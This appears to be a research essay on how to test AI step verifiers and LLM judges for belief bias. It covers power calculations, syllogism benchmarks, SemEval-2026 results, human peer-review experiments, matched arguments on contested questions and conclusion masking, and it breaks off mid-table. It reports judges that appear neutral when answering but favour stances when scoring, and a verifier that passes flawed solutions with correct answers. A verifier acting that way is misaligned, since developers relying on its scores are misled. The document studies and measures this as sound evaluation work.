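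A tester who finds no difference also needs evidence that the verifier could have shown one. Before their main experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked whether instructions to be lenient or strict changed the rate at which each model flagged correct traces by more than noise. Telling Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to be strict raised this rate by 12.3 points, but telling it to be lenient lowered the rate by only 1.8 points, with an interval that included zero. They conclude that finding no shift towards leniency in this model would be weak evidence that there was none.

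### How many pairs and how many topics

The number of pairs depends on how much the differences vary and how small an effect the tester wants to detect. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power,

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If σ is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, the tester needs about 126 pairs. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 785. Asking whether the direction affects valid and invalid steps differently means comparing two averages, which for a difference of 0.05 takes about 252 pairs of each kind.

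These numbers assume that the pairs are independent, and pairs about the same topic usually aren't. If a verifier favours rent control, all of its rent-control pairs may lean the same way. With m pairs per topic and a correlation of r between differences within a topic, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With six pairs per topic and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so the required number of pairs doubles from 126 to 252, spread over 42 topics. Adding topics helps much more than adding pairs on the same few topics, especially for estimating the slope. If the tester measures the verifier's preference once per topic, 252 pairs provide only 42 different values of f_i.

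The confidence intervals have to reflect this as well. A common method is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole topics at random, with all of their pairs, and recalculates the result each time. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had 465 traces but only 50 earlier exchanges to place before them, so they used the same method to draw whole groups of traces that shared an exchange. For their main comparison, this typically made the intervals 14% wider than treating the traces as independent.

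Showing that a verifier treats both directions alike takes an equivalence test, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may just reflect a small sample. The tester chooses a margin in advance, which is the largest acceptable difference, and claims symmetry only if the data rule out anything larger. At the 5% level, this usually means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions.

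Suppose the margin is 0.05 in either direction and the average difference is 0.01, again with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 40 independent pairs, the interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.06. The average difference is not significant, but the true difference could still be larger than 0.05. With 126 pairs, the interval is about −0.02 to 0.04, which supports a claim of symmetry within the margin. To have an 80% chance of reaching that result, the tester needs about 137 pairs if the true difference is zero and about 275 if it is 0.02.

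A claim of symmetric treatment needs an equivalence margin for the slope as well as for the averages, because opposite effects can cancel in an average. If the claim covers both valid and invalid steps, it also needs margins for c and d'. The margins should depend on how the verifier will be used. A difference of 0.05 may not matter when a person reviews every verdict, but it could matter a great deal when a developer trains another model on millions of its scores.

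Even a very small measured effect shows only that the true effect is probably below some limit, not that it is zero. In a separate experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri varied whether the verifier's instructions assigned later repairs to the verifier itself or to another model. None of the 15 comparisons was significant, and the estimated effects were between 0.015 and 0.374 percentage points, within each model's noise. They reported the effect as below roughly half a percentage point.

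## Crossing validity with believability

Belief bias is the tendency to let a conclusion's believability influence judgements of validity. Psychologists usually measure it with syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises about categories lead to a conclusion. Researchers who study language models often call the bias a content effect. They count a conclusion as believable, or plausible, if it is true in the real world.

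A full test crosses validity with believability, which gives four kinds of syllogism. These examples are reworded from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | Every bird has feathers.<br>Every robin is a bird.<br>So every robin has feathers. | Every mammal walks.<br>Every whale is a mammal.<br>So every whale walks. |
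| Invalid | Every flower needs water.<br>Every rose needs water.<br>So every rose is a flower. | Every insect needs oxygen.<br>Every mouse needs oxygen.<br>So every mouse is an insect. |

The two valid arguments share one form, and the two invalid ones share another. A reasoner with belief bias will tend to accept the argument about roses and reject the one about whales.

### Validity from form alone

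This is the most controlled kind of conclusion-swap test, because a syllogism's validity depends only on its form. The two invalid examples share a form that is invalid for any categories, and a short program can check every possible form. The tester therefore needs nobody to rate the arguments, and can make a conclusion unbelievable by substituting different categories without changing the argument's validity.

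The answer key depends on the convention that every category has at least one member. Under that convention, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* counts 27 of the 64 combinations of premises as allowing a valid conclusion. One of its examples is "All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. Some dogs are canines." Without the convention, both premises would be true even if there were no labradors, so the conclusion wouldn't follow.

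Ambiguous English wording can also cause disagreements with the answer key. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, examined 21 apparent errors that their system made on 500 syllogisms, and traced ten of them to mistakes in the answer key. Other disagreements came from premises such as "It is not true that any flower is a plant." In the answer key, this means that no flower is a plant, but it can also mean that some flowers are not plants.

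The design also can't hold the plausibility of the premises fixed. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, such as "Every mammal walks", so a verifier may reject the whale argument because of that premise. The invalid arguments in the bottom row of the table have only true premises, so acceptance rates for such arguments are cleaner evidence of belief bias.

### Measured effects in people and models

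The 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard remains the usual point of comparison. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* provides a way to summarise such results in one number. Let H and F be the shares of valid and invalid arguments that a reasoner accepts, with subscripts for believable (b) and unbelievable (u) conclusions. Then

content effect = ½ × [(H_b − H_u) + (F_b − F_u)]

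It is 0 if believability makes no difference and 1 if the reasoner goes by believability alone. (As a difference in acceptance rates, it can't distinguish a change of threshold from a loss of discrimination.)

The team behind that paper built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and held back 30% of them for testing. Here are the acceptance rates of two of their ten models, with the 1983 rates for comparison:

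| Reasoner | Valid, believable (%) | Valid, unbelievable (%) | Invalid, believable (%) | Invalid, unbelievable (%) | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in 1983 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning first | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | 97 | 61 | 9 | 3 | 0.21 |
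| Qwen3-14B, written reasoning first | 95 | 93 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

Believability clearly affected both models when they answered immediately, but most of the effect disappeared when they wrote out their reasoning first. Even the effect on Qwen3-14B's immediate answers is hard to interpret, because most of it comes from valid arguments, where an unbelievable conclusion always comes with a false premise. Believability raised the model's acceptance of valid arguments by 36 points but of invalid ones by only 6.

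*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* tested more models on fewer items. The team took 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each by replacing the terms with nonsense words, switching the order of the premises, or doing both. Fourteen models judged all 160 under four kinds of prompt and three sampling temperatures. The team measured bias as accuracy where validity and believability agree minus accuracy where they conflict. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and was positive for 12 of the 14 models.

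That average probably overstates the effect, because the team counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. The published totals imply that 18 valid and 20 invalid syllogisms had believable conclusions, while 58 valid and 64 invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Most of the "agreeing" items are therefore invalid, while most of the "conflicting" items are valid. A model that ignored the content and always answered "incorrect" would get 78% of the agreeing items right and 26% of the conflicting ones, which gives a bias of +52 points.

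More generally, if a model's acceptance rates don't depend on believability at all, its expected bias on these items is

52.4 × (share of invalid arguments rejected − share of valid arguments accepted)

Both shares follow from the precision and recall that the study reports for each model. For the two largest positive scores, another high one and the most negative one, the formula gives:

| Model | Valid arguments accepted (%) | Reported bias (points) | Expected with no belief effect (points) |
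| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43 | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | −13.7 | −25 |

So Llama 3.2 3B got the highest bias score mainly because it rejected nearly everything. It also gave the same verdict on the ordinary and nonsense versions of a syllogism 92% of the time, which would be odd if it relied heavily on content. Gemma's score was negative despite an effect of about 11 points in the usual direction. By the same calculation, overall strictness or leniency accounts for about 7 of the 10.8 points across all 14 models, and believability for about 4.

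The four most accurate models got at least 99% of the syllogisms right and had bias scores below 2 points, but items this easy leave little room for an effect to show.

Content effects also occur outside ordinary syllogisms. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested models on arguments about what is obligatory and what is certain, using content that fits common sense, content that contradicts it, and nonsense. They report human-like content effects in both kinds of argument. Most people would find one of the counterintuitive statements, "It is not obligatory to care for your children", objectionable as well as wrong, so it is hard to separate the effects of belief and preference in such items.

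### Validity and plausibility inside the models

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* looks for the cause of the effect in the models' activations. The team computed a validity direction by subtracting the average activations before "invalid" answers from those before "valid" answers. They computed a plausibility direction the same way, using the model's judgments of whether single statements were true.

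The validity and plausibility directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). The similarity between validity and either of two control concepts was at most 0.13. Steering a model along the plausibility direction could flip its verdicts on validity. Models with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects.

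This is decent evidence that models mix up validity and truth, but the shared direction may partly reflect a general tendency to approve. "Valid" and "true" are both ways to approve of a claim, and neither control task asks whether a claim is right, so they don't rule this out. The overlap was also about as large with written reasoning as without, so it doesn't explain why written reasoning helps.

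To separate the two concepts, the team added the difference between a model's average activations when judging validity and when judging plausibility. At the best layer, this reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, with almost no change in accuracy.

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used a different steering direction, the average activations for correct verdicts minus those for wrong ones. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms from templates and steered eight small models at a range of strengths, reporting the best. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 73.6%, but steering did not improve two of the eight models at any strength.

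Steering Llama 3.2 3B, one of those two, in one direction improved its accuracy on valid arguments, and steering it in the other did so on invalid ones, much as moving a threshold would. Valentino and colleagues therefore let the direction of steering depend on the argument. Their method, K-CAST, finds the labelled training examples whose activations are most like those for the new syllogism. It pushes the model towards "valid" if most of these examples are valid, and towards "invalid" otherwise. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6%.

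K-CAST shows that the activations contain useful information about validity. But the search for similar examples is itself a validity classifier, so the gain doesn't show that the language model has become better at ignoring content. The classification may also be easy, since a similar example could be one built from the same template.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions for language-processing systems. In Task 11 of the 2026 round, teams had to build systems that judge syllogisms by form and ignore plausibility. Subtask 1 is in English, and the other three subtasks add irrelevant premises, more languages, or both.

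*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes the 960 labelled syllogisms that teams received for subtask 1. The 480 valid syllogisms are split evenly between believable and unbelievable conclusions. Of the 480 invalid ones, 234 have believable conclusions and 246 have unbelievable ones. The test set for the official ranking has 191 syllogisms.

The competition's content effect takes four steps to compute:

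1. Find the percentage accuracy in each of the four groups.
2. Take the gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions, once for valid and once for invalid arguments, and average the two.
3. Take the gap between valid and invalid arguments, once for believable and once for unbelievable conclusions, and average the two.
4. Average the results of steps 2 and 3.

All gaps are absolute values. In a typical case of belief bias, steps 2 and 3 give the same number. For the 1983 rates, both give 65 points, which matches the 0.65 from the earlier formula. The two steps give different numbers for a verifier that leans towards one verdict whatever the content. A verifier that always answers "valid" scores 0 in step 2 and 100 in step 3, so its content effect is 50 even though it has no belief bias.

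Akinfaderin and Diallo tested a system in which a language model translates each syllogism into logic and Z3, a formal solver, decides whether it is valid. The system got about 98% of invalid syllogisms right but only 52% of valid ones, because translation errors usually broke the link between premises and conclusion. The content effect was 26.3, even though average accuracy for believable and unbelievable conclusions differed by only 3.4 points among valid syllogisms and 0.8 among invalid ones.

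The official ranking uses a combined score:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Accuracy and content effect are both in percentage points. The official result of Kartáč and colleagues confirms this, since an accuracy of 95.29 and a content effect of 3.21 give their published score of 39.08. With an accuracy of 90 and a content effect of 5, the natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79, so the score is 90/2.79, or 32.2. Mistakenly entering the content effect as 0.05 would give 85.8.

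The penalty rises fastest when the content effect is near zero. The test set has about 48 syllogisms in each group, so a single mistake lowers one group's accuracy by about 2 points, which produces a content effect of about 1 and drops the score from 100 to 58. A system that makes four mistakes, one in each group, has a content effect of zero and scores almost 98.

Kartáč and colleagues calculate that an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would have an expected content effect of about 2.3 from chance alone, which would reduce its score to less than half of a perfect one. When they compared the submissions to subtask 1 with simulated unbiased systems, only four had a content effect too large to explain by chance. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of which systems have less belief bias.

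Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report the best possible score on subtask 1, 100.0, using a system with a symbolic judge. The system uses pattern matching and a language model to extract the form of each syllogism, then looks that form up in a table of the 24 valid forms. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) takes a similar approach, rewriting the syllogisms in a standard form and parsing them with fixed rules.

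Language models did worse without a symbolic judge. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced the real terms. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes small language models trained on a mixture of ordinary and symbolic language.

| System | What decides validity | Accuracy (%) | Content effect | Score |
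| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fu and colleagues | Table of valid forms | 100 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned language model | 96.34 | 2.15 | 44.86 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo (own cross-validation) | Five language-model classifiers, with Z3 for close votes | 94.3 | 2.85 | 41.88 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Prover9, a theorem prover | 95.29 | 3.21 | 39.08 |
| *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* | Small language models | not given | not given | 27.80 |

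The gap between first and second place in this table looks enormous, but an accuracy of 96.34% on 191 items is only seven mistakes.

Kartáč and colleagues tested the same 4B model with and without a prover, so their comparison is more informative about what a prover adds. When the model translated the syllogisms and the prover judged them, accuracy on their 500 development items was 95.8% and the content effect was 2.3. When the model judged the syllogisms directly, accuracy fell to 84.2% and the content effect rose to 14.7.

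Adding a prover doesn't fully protect a system from belief bias, since a language model still reads the content when it translates the argument for the prover. Akinfaderin and Diallo's system used Z3 only when its five classifiers split three to two. Z3 overruled the majority 30 times, 11 of them wrongly. In all 11 errors, it rejected a valid syllogism because of a bad translation, and eight of those syllogisms had unbelievable content. That could easily be chance, but it is also what one would expect if unbelievable content made translation harder.

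### From one step to many

Syllogism results apply only partly to step verifiers. A syllogism is a one-step trace, so its conclusion is also the step being scored. The test can therefore show whether a verifier scores a step higher because that step is believable, but not whether a believable *final* conclusion makes the verifier score flawed earlier steps higher.

The instructions differ as well. The models in these studies were told to judge whether the conclusion follows. A generative verifier with a general instruction to find errors could reasonably reject "every whale walks" because it is false, and it should do so under Jia and colleagues' definition. A PRM may have no instructions at all, in which case its standard for a correct step depends on its training labels.

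Good performance on syllogisms also doesn't guarantee good performance on longer traces. GPT-oss-20B got 99.5% of the 160 syllogisms right, with a bias of 0.8 points, but in the VAIR study it passed roughly 43% of the flawed mathematical solutions that had correct answers. A developer who had tested the model only on syllogisms would have missed this weakness. Length isn't necessarily the cause, because the two tests also differ in subject, in prompt, and in whether the favoured conclusion is believable or known to be correct.

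Remedies may not carry over either. Valentino and colleagues tried their fixed-strength steering on ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for one model and from 53.6% to 56.4% for another, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for a third.

A multi-step version of the test can keep a formal answer key while separating the flaw from the believable or unbelievable conclusion. Here is an invented example:

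- Premises: All robins are norbs. All plims are norbs. All plims have feathers.
- Step 1: So all robins are plims.
- Step 2: So all robins have feathers.

Step 1 is invalid, because robins and plims could be different kinds of norb. Step 2 follows from step 1 and the third premise. Changing the second premise to "All norbs are plims" makes step 1 valid, and changing "feathers" to "gills" throughout makes the conclusion unbelievable. Making neither, one or both of these changes gives all four combinations of validity and believability, with the same wording for step 1 in each.

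The invented terms also make the premises easier to match. No single premise contradicts background knowledge, although the premises of the valid "gills" version can't all be true.

The tester then compares the marks on step 1. If the verifier accepts the invalid version more often when the argument leads to feathers than when it leads to gills, the believability of the final conclusion has affected the verifier's judgement of an earlier step. The test works for left-to-right PRMs too, because the word "feathers" or "gills" already appears in the premises. The tester can add more invented categories between the flaw and the conclusion to see whether the effect weakens with distance.

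Small effects on single steps could become large over long traces. Suppose a verifier accepts 99% of valid steps when the final conclusion is believable and 97% when it is not. If its errors are independent and a trace passes only if the verifier accepts every step, it will pass about 90% of sound ten-step traces with believable conclusions, but only about 74% of those with unbelievable ones.

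## Opposite arguments on contested questions

A syllogism's form settles whether it is valid, so a tester can check the verifier's judgement against a known answer. Questions such as whether capital punishment deters murder, or whether eating meat is wrong, have no agreed answer. On such a question, the favoured conclusion can only be the one the verifier prefers or already believes. The tester also can't infer an error in the steps from either conclusion, as they could from a wrong answer in mathematics. The tester therefore has to show that two opposing arguments are equally good before treating a difference in their scores as bias.

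Single steps can still be right or wrong. "Murder rates are higher in states with the death penalty, so the death penalty causes murder" is a bad inference whether or not the death penalty deters murder.

Closely matched wording or blinded human raters can provide evidence that the arguments are equal in quality, but the verifier's own scores can't, because they are what is being tested.

### The same methods with opposite results

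Mahoney (1977) tried this design on people in *Publication Prejudices*, sending a fictitious paper to 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist journal and receiving 67 reviews. The paper was about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop, which behaviourists almost uniformly denied. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods. One group also saw results that supported the behaviourist view, and another saw results that contradicted it, because Mahoney had exchanged the labels and data of two curves. A third group saw no results, and two more saw ambiguous ones.

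| | Results for behaviourism | Results against it | No results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the methods (0 to 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Recommendation (0 to 6) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Reviewers who pointed out the error (%) | 25.0 | 71.4 | 35.7 |

The last row comes from a typing mistake that Mahoney overlooked. In the paper, the experimenters divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. The row gives his most relevant result for step verifiers because the same flaw appeared in the same place regardless of the direction of the results.

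The result is also fragile. The percentages imply that 3 of 12 reviewers pointed out the error in one group and 10 of 14 in the other. If one more reviewer in the first group had pointed it out, the difference would not have been statistically significant. A reviewer who liked the paper might also have seen the error and not bothered to mention it. Generative verifiers raise the same problem, so a tester should instruct them to list every error, however minor.

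The reviewers who saw no results pointed out the error about as often as those who saw welcome ones. This could mean that unwelcome results made reviewers more critical, rather than that welcome results made them careless. But the groups are small, and the reviewers without results had less chance of spotting the error because they didn't see a later table with data for 12 children.

Mahoney also assumed the reviewers were behaviourists because of their link to the journal, and did not measure their views. The reviewers barely agreed with one another on the quality of the methods. They had predicted agreement of 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the actual figure was 0.03.

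Later experiments support the general pattern. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (EASE, 2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, scored its methods lower, and were less likely to recommend it. The effect may be smaller than these experiments suggest, though. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* covers a later preregistered field experiment that found a preference for significant results, but not a huge one. Both experiments tested for a preference for positive findings in general, so they don't show that reviewers favour their own theories.

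### Mixed evidence and exchanged labels

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, did measure their readers' views. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with strong, consistent opinions on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method supported which finding, so a preference for one method could not explain the results.

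The students then rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8. In 2014, Guess and Coppock (2020) asked 118 people the same questions online, using closely adapted materials.

| Readers | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Supporters, replication | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
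| Opponents, replication | −0.56 | 2.25 | −2.81 |

The bias in the ratings has replicated well, but the experiment's more famous claim, that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart, has not. The students *reported* that their views had become more extreme, but Lord and colleagues had no control group and did not compare the students' opinions before and after. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found polarisation, though Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call it real but infrequent. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different mixes of evidence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they read.

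People can give a study a lower rating because they dislike its conclusion and still learn from it. The same could be true of a language model, so a model that changes its opinion when it reads a good argument may still score arguments unfairly, and testers need to test its scores separately.

In both of these designs, readers judged an overall quality on which reasonable people might differ. In Kahan and colleagues' 2013 experiment, the inference had a correct answer, though the political question behind it did not. They gave 1,111 American adults a table in which, as in the invented table of towns, comparing counts instead of rates gives the wrong answer. The table was about a skin cream for some people and a ban on carrying concealed handguns for others. Within each topic, the researchers swapped the column headings to reverse the conclusion.

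People read the handgun table correctly more often when the correct reading suited their politics, and this gap was larger among those who were better with numbers. Attempts to replicate the link with numerical skill have had mixed results. The design is still the best human model for a test of step verifiers because both versions use the same arithmetic, so nobody has to rate them for quality. But the participants drew the inference themselves, whereas a verifier checks an inference that someone else has written.

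### What language-model judges have scored

Three recent studies of language models deal with contested questions, and none of them had models score individual steps.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political controversies. Each has two possible stances. For each stance, a model wrote an argument of up to 100 words, and another copy of the same model judged it. The judge either scored each argument by itself on a ten-point scale or compared the two and could call a tie. The team also had the models answer the questions directly, with a neutral answer as an option. These are the results for 100 political and social debate topics:

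| Model | Neutral when answering (%) | Equal scores when judging separately (%) | Ties when comparing (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 18 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 23 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 32 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 26 | 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 30 | 13 |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that models that look neutral when they answer take sides when they judge. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. A judge with no preference that scored every argument 6, 7, 8 or 9 at random would give two arguments the same score 25% of the time, which is about the rate in the middle column. Comparing two different texts will also rarely end in a tie, because one is usually slightly better written. To show that a judge prefers a stance, a tester would need to find that the same stance keeps winning when new arguments replace the old ones.

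The team tried something close to this by changing which models wrote the two sides of a debate. They report that judges kept their initial stance regardless of which models were debating. But the stable measure was the share of ties, and a judge could call the same number of ties while picking different winners.

The evidence of equal quality also has a problem, because it relies on scores from the judges whose fairness is in question. The average gap between the winning and losing arguments was 1.13 points, which the team takes as a sign that models can argue both sides equally well. But a judge that favoured one stance could give a weak argument for it the same score as a strong argument against it.

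The team also had GPT-4o judge bare stances, such as "Yes" and "No", to see whether it preferred one side when neither came with an argument. On the debate topics, 584 of the 600 scores were 1, the lowest possible, and 95% of the pairs tied. These scores are almost useless for measuring preference, because the judge was marking both answers down for being short. Asking the model for its view avoids this problem.

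Pate and colleagues tested whether the cues that bias people's political reasoning have the same effect on language models. They repeated four human studies that had used cues such as telling people they would have to justify their party affiliation. In two of the studies, the models rated whole arguments for and against a policy. Most models' ratings correlated moderately with people's ratings in one of these two studies, but the ratings did not correlate significantly in the other. No model's support for the policies closely followed the human pattern.

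This result doesn't show that the models are fair. Party cues affected the human ratings, so a perfectly impartial model would match them badly, and so would a model with a strong bias of its own. The arguments for and against each policy also weren't matched. The study helps decide whether models can stand in for survey respondents, but it doesn't show whether they would mark the same inference differently for opposite conclusions.

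The last of the three studies, *Consistency Is Not Validity*, shows how a model can pass one test of even-handedness without judging any better. The team trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, judged them in pairs, and was trained on the results. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie.

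After training, reversing the two options in ambiguous moral scenarios changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. However, its judgement did not improve. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the framing of a user's question 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%.

Another of the study's measures is closer to a conclusion swap. It is how often a model sides with the narrator of a personal dispute, whichever party tells the story. The rate was 45.3% before training and 44.0% after. A model that agrees with both parties treats them identically, and a step verifier that accepts every argument would likewise show no difference between matched traces.

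The study also gives a reason not to substitute whole-argument scores for step scores. The judge considered 15 aspects of each argument, then gave separate preferences for logic, rhetoric, responsiveness to other views, and overall quality. On arguments written by people, the small model's overall preference agreed most often with its preference on rhetoric, while a larger model's agreed most often with its preference on logic. If a judge like the small one scored a favoured argument higher, the difference might be due to style, and the judge might rate the inferences on both sides equally.

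### A valid argument from a rejected premise

Moral arguments are hard to match because the premises are often what people disagree about. Here are three invented arguments about factory farming:

| | Argument A | Argument B | Argument C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Any practice that causes great suffering for little benefit is wrong. | Any practice that harms only beings that cannot speak is permissible. | Any practice that was unknown in ancient Rome is wrong. |
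| 2 | Factory farming causes great suffering for little benefit. | Factory farming harms only beings that cannot speak. | Factory farming was unknown in ancient Rome. |
| 3 | So factory farming is wrong. | So factory farming is permissible. | So factory farming is wrong. |

A and B have the same form but reach opposite conclusions: every practice of some kind has a certain moral status, factory farming is a practice of that kind, so factory farming has that status. Step 3 is valid in both, but most people would reject B's first premise because it also implies that harming babies is permissible.

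Suppose a verifier scores step 3 at 0.95 in A and 0.70 in B. It may be biased against B's conclusion, or it may have marked the inference down because it rated B's premise low. Comparing A and B alone can't show which, because B has both the low-rated premise and the different conclusion.

Argument C separates them. Its first premise is also one that most people reject, since it would rule out vaccination, but its conclusion is the same as A's. The tester has the verifier rate each premise by itself in a new session, and then score step 3 with an instruction to take lines 1 and 2 as true. Here are two possible sets of results:

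| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of premise 1 by itself | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score for step 3, if the premise spills over | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Score for step 3, if the conclusion matters | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

In the first pattern, the verifier marks down any inference from a premise it rejects, whichever side the inference supports. This is an error, but not a bias against one conclusion. In the second, the rejected premise makes no difference in C, so the low score in B must have another cause, most likely the conclusion. The tester would need more topics to rule out an effect of the word "permissible".

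The low rating for B's premise is not an error in either pattern. A person who is sure that factory farming is wrong can reasonably reject one of B's premises, because if the conclusion is false and the inference is valid, at least one premise must be false. This reasoning doesn't justify faulting step 3, because it depends on step 3 being valid.

The tester also needs an invalid version of each argument, which can be made by reversing the first line. A's first line becomes "Any practice that is wrong causes great suffering for little benefit", and B's becomes "Any practice that is permissible harms only beings that cannot speak". Step 3 no longer follows in either argument. A verifier that passes the invalid A and fails the invalid B might be relying on the conclusion, but the reversed premises need their own ratings, since reversing a claim can change how plausible it is.

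People rarely set out moral arguments this fully. They are more likely to write "Animals can't speak, so farming them is fine" and leave the general principle unstated. Strictly, the step is invalid as written. A verifier might supply the missing premise for conclusions it is biased toward and mark the gap as an error for others. That bias would be hard to measure because there is no agreed rule for how much a verifier should fill in. Stating every premise avoids this problem but makes the test less like ordinary writing.

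Many moral arguments also depend on which of two duties matters more, and logical form can't settle that. *Consistency Is Not Validity* used a formal solver to confirm that each dilemma was real, meaning that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. The solver could not represent one duty outweighing the other. If a step says "keeping the promise matters more than preventing the harm", no proof can show that it is as good as the opposite step. The tester has to rely on human raters, or state the ranking as a premise and test only what follows from it.

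### The false-balance objection

Treating both sides alike can seem wrong when the evidence clearly favours one. For example, Radharapu and colleagues ask in their benchmark whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. They acknowledge that people may disagree about whether such a question lacks a consensus, and that a neutral answer isn't always right. A judge that calls a tie on this question may just be worse informed than one that picks a side.

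The reply is that a matched-trace test requires equal marks for matching inferences, which doesn't imply that their conclusions are equally well supported. A verifier can rate "Adam was a historical figure" as certainly false and still mark it as following from "Everyone named in Genesis was a historical figure" and "Genesis names Adam", while rating the first of those premises near zero.

I think this reply is right for deductive steps, but it needs more care when a step draws a probable conclusion from evidence.

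Suppose ten good trials found that a drug works and one equally good trial found that it doesn't. "Ten of the eleven trials found an effect, so the drug probably works" is a better inference than "One of the eleven trials found no effect, so the drug probably doesn't work". A tester who expected the two inferences to get equal scores would penalise a verifier for correctly scoring the first one higher.

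A fair comparison would use another drug with the reverse results, where ten trials found no effect and one found an effect. Even then, background knowledge about medicine can make one conclusion more probable than the other, since most candidate drugs fail. The tester can avoid most of this problem by limiting the step to a claim about which conclusion the trials favor, not whether the drug works. There may also be good reasons to spend longer checking a surprising claim, but they don't change whether a given step follows.

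The way a developer presents the scores can still create false balance. If a website shows two arguments about vaccines with "validity: 0.95" beside each, many readers will conclude that the two sides are equally credible, even if one argument starts from an invented statistic. Showing premise ratings next to the step scores would make that mistake less likely.

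## Hiding the conclusion from the verifier

Unlike a swap, conclusion masking needs only one version of an argument, so the tester does not have to show that two versions are equally good, which can be hard on contested questions. The tester removes or disguises the conclusion, has the verifier score the steps, and compares those scores with the ones it gives when the conclusion is visible.

A verifier can learn where an argument is heading from several places:

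- the final answer in the trace
- a reference answer that the developer supplies alongside the trace
- the question, if it contains the claim to be established, as in "Show that all robins have feathers"
- the steps that come after the one it is scoring

A tester has to hide the conclusion everywhere it appears in the verifier's prompt. *PRISM* (2026), an inference system that caps a trace's score at 0.3 if the answer looks wrong, gives its verifier the proposed answer separately from the steps, so a tester would have to blank it in both places.

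### Four methods on one trace

Here is the earlier argument about robins, with a question added:

- Question: Show that all robins have feathers.
- Premises: All robins are norbs. All plims are norbs. All plims have feathers.
- Step 1: So all robins are plims.
- Step 2: So all robins have feathers.

The tester wants to know whether the believable conclusion makes the verifier more lenient about step 1, which is invalid.

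| Method | What the verifier reads when it scores step 1 | What it can still learn about the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting the trace short | The question, the premises and step 1 | All of it, from the question |
| Placeholder | Everything, with "X" in place of "feathers" throughout | It concerns some property of robins, and feathers are an obvious guess |
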